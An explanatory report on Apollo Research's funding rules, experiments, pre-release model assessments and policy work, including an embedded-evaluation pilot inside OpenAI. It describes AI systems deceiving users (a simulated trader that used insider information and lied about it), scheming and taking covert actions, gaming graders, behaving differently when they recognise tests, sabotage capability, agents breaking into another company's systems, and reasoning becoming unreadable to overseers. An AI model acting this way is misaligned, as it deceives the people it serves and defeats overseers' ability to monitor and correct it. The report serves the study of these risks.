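Fees would make Apollo less dependent on donors, but they come from the companies whose models it tests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the change into a company, says that it generally asks those it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators should be paid properly, as in established industries. The post also sets out four rules on conflicts of interest:

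- Apollo takes no work for which the pay depends on the result.
- It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation sits out Apollo's evaluation of it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on pay that depends on results deals with the crudest problem, but evaluators, like financial auditors, still want to be hired again. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without some industry-wide mechanism of accountability. No evaluator can provide such a mechanism alone.

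The ban on other grants and investments would stop Anthropic from buying shares in Apollo, but it applies to organisations, so as published it would not have excluded Tallinn, Moskovitz, Hubinger or Hume. METR has a stricter rule. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that its practice is stricter than this. The rule as stated still allows gifts from an investor who is neither an executive nor someone METR works with on those decisions, and METR has accepted support through SFF.

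Apollo's new business creates a conflict of interest that the four rules don't clearly address. Apollo is offering its monitoring tools first to companies that lead in developing or using AI agents, and it plans to keep testing leading developers' models, so it could evaluate a company that is also a Watcher customer. Nothing in the published rules prevents this, because a sale is neither a grant nor an investment. Apollo has released only some details of its policy, and the full version may address this conflict.

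## Apollo's work with AI developers and governments

Apollo's first widely noticed result came in November 2023, five months after its launch, and required no special access to anyone's models. Hubinger's worry about access became important later, when Apollo began assessing models for their developers.

### Experiments

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the experiment, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was in charge of trading for a simulated investment firm. The model received messages saying that the firm was in trouble and needed a good quarter. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The manager had made it clear that the firm did not accept insider trading, but GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those,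 it gave the manager a false reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to lie.

Members of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce demonstrated the simulated trader at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month. It suited a summit because politicians don't need a technical background to understand insider trading. It was limited as evidence because the researchers had built only one scenario, with a lot of pressure on the model. They showed that a model could deceive its user without being told to, but not how often this happened in ordinary use.

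Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo tested six leading models in December 2024 and found that several could scheme when strongly pushed to pursue a goal.

By September 2025, Apollo was also working with OpenAI on a possible remedy, which was to train models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. The researchers counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they tested dozens of scenarios and saw such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After the training, the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from about 13% to 0.4%.

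That drop may overstate the improvement, because models were getting better at recognising tests and took fewer covert actions when they recognised one. Suppose a model acts covertly at a rate *u* when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the measured rate is (1 − *r*) × *u*. With made-up values of 80% for *r* and 2% for *u*, researchers would measure 0.4%, while the rate in real use could be 2%. That would still be much better than 13%, although the 13% could be too low for the same reason.

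Apollo and OpenAI returned to the problem in a study published in July 2026. Visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in leading models, and Apollo wanted to know whether they were better aligned or just better at doing what they believed would earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

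Comparing stages of the same run is a good way to isolate what the training did. But the result comes from a single run without safety training, so we can't infer from it how strongly a finished product would favour its grader. The result still makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, because a model that tries to please its grader has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks somebody is grading it.

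### Assessments of new models

Apollo also tests models for companies that are about to release them. The companies describe this work in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, so outsiders can confirm that it happened without relying on Apollo. Apollo lists sixteen assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, of which twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

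In its 18-month update, Apollo Research (2024) named Google DeepMind as a partner alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. The public list includes no assessments for Google DeepMind, Amazon or Microsoft, though Apollo may have done private work for them. By the time of the update, money seems to have been a bigger problem than access. Apollo said it had resolved most of the challenges from its first year, but it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic donors, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising.

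The early assessments followed the founders' plan to break deception into parts. Apollo tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks that measured self-awareness and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The model did well when answering questions but poorly when it had to apply these abilities as an agent, so Apollo thought it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. To its credit, Apollo later reported that its tests for such precursors had poorly predicted how models did in its direct tests for scheming. This was a setback for part of the 2023 agenda, and it weakens the reassurance about GPT-4o.

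Apollo Research's strongest published warning came in May 2025 and concerned an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model it had previously studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying it either inside or outside the company. Anthropic released a later version and believed it had largely fixed the problem, but had not repeated Apollo's tests on that version. Anthropic had also found related problems in its own testing, so it's hard to say whether Apollo's warning changed the model or only confirmed what Anthropic already knew.

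The assessments since December 2025 have been calmer:

| Model | Date | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Scheming broadly comparable to other recent models; unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through it |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, above the human baselines |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No formal assessment |
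| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Low rates of covert deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, comparable to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than with the comparison models |
| Meta Muse Spark | May 2026 | The highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen |
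| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with the comparison models |

Apollo's summaries became less reassuring in one respect. Apollo described GPT-5.2 as unlikely to be *capable* of catastrophic harm through scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it said only that it had found no evidence of substantially more risk than with other models. This comparison is less useful if the earlier models were already risky, and risk could grow through a series of increases that are each too small to count as substantial.

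The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.3-Codex suggest a reason for the change. Evaluators can worry less about a model's intentions while it is unable to do serious damage. Once it can, they have to show that it won't, which is much harder if the model can tell when it is being tested.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no blatant misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time. Anthropic released the model anyway, which showed that a developer could do so without Apollo's assessment. Apollo's refusal was honest, and similar in spirit to its founders' promise to make it known if their tools weren't good enough.

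OpenAI had similar trouble when it ran Apollo's tests on an experimental model. By the end of one phase of training, the model's reasoning about its tests and training had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. A model can also recognise a test correctly but be wrong about which answer the test rewards. How often models mention being tested is therefore only a rough guide to how much the tests can be trusted.

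### Working inside the companies

In May 2026, Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority. By then, its main questions were whether future models would have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences would fail. It still planned to test current models, partly to distinguish behaviour consistent across them from the quirks of one system. But an evaluator who receives a nearly finished model sees little of how training shaped it.

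In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Apollo had already been arguing for this kind of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company while it trains and uses its models. It made the case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Its main example was an incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Apollo argued that a test of the final model could not have caught this because the incident happened much earlier in development.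 Apollo is right about the timing, but an embedded evaluator would still have needed to be looking at the relevant agents to catch it.

Apollo also pointed out that a developer's procedures can matter as much as its model. For example, a good monitor gives little protection if it covers only some of the places where the developer uses the model. An outsider can't check the monitor's coverage by testing the model alone.

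Access by itself was not enough for Apollo. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that the exercise might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too few resources or their findings had little influence on developers' decisions. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors:

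- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

The claims are more useful together. A model that behaves well in tests may have recognised that it was being tested, so an evaluator also needs to examine its training and its behaviour in real work. A lack of reported problems in real work is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them.

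On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced a pilot with OpenAI based on these claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to relevant training data, monitoring systems and staff. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

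OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish information that rests on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could be a serious restriction, since much of the advantage of working inside a company is being able to ask people what happened. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell readers so.

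Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, soon made a similar complaint, objecting that OpenAI was limiting the job to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce, one of three other evaluators OpenAI had chosen, also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

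Apollo criticised OpenAI while Apollo staff were working there, even though OpenAI accounts for three-quarters of Apollo's listed assessments. This is better evidence of Apollo's independence than a written policy. But although Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its investigation, those limits may still leave it unable to say, at the end of the pilot, whether some of the four claims are true.

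### Governments

The British government was Apollo's first important official partner. The Frontier AI Taskforce named Apollo as a partner in its second progress report, in October 2023, shortly before the summit. The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The evidence for what happened next comes mainly from Apollo. Apollo says the institute contracted it to develop evaluations for deception, and by the end of 2024 Apollo was describing an expanded partnership. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, in November 2024 Apollo also adopted Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations, and promised to contribute features to it.

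A contract to build tests is stronger evidence of trust than a place on a list of partners, but it doesn't show how the institute used the tests or whether they changed a decision.

Apollo also reported joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Membership was a much weaker endorsement, since the consortium had more than 200 members at its launch. In May 2026, Apollo said that US government interest had increased significantly and that it would open a Washington office in June. The office was to advise on risks such as loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

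Much of Apollo's other policy work is publicly available advice. It published a guide to governing AI that companies use internally, before or without releasing it, and contributed a chapter on how the European Union's AI Act applies to such use. Apollo also says that a member of its governance team led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That role suggests that other experts took Apollo seriously, but none of these publications shows that a government adopted its advice.

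Hobbhahn testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, the best-documented example of official attention to Apollo. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists him as a witness, along with Painter of METR. Kokotajlo, the mission director on Apollo's board, also testified. Tallinn had helped to fund both Apollo and METR through SFF.

Hobbhahn argued that models were becoming more capable faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor or control them. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he illustrated the pace with a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

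Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable by humans. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, according to Liu. He explained that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that humans could not fully understand. Developers could train other models to interpret such reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

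Two of Hobbhahn's recommendations would also benefit Apollo's business, because it evaluates models and sells monitoring tools. That doesn't make them wrong, and Apollo had argued for independent audits since its launch, long before it had a product to sell. But senators had reason to want the same advice from people with nothing to gain from it. The senators disagreed about how far to go. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, while Gallego doubted that China's government, which heavily restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.
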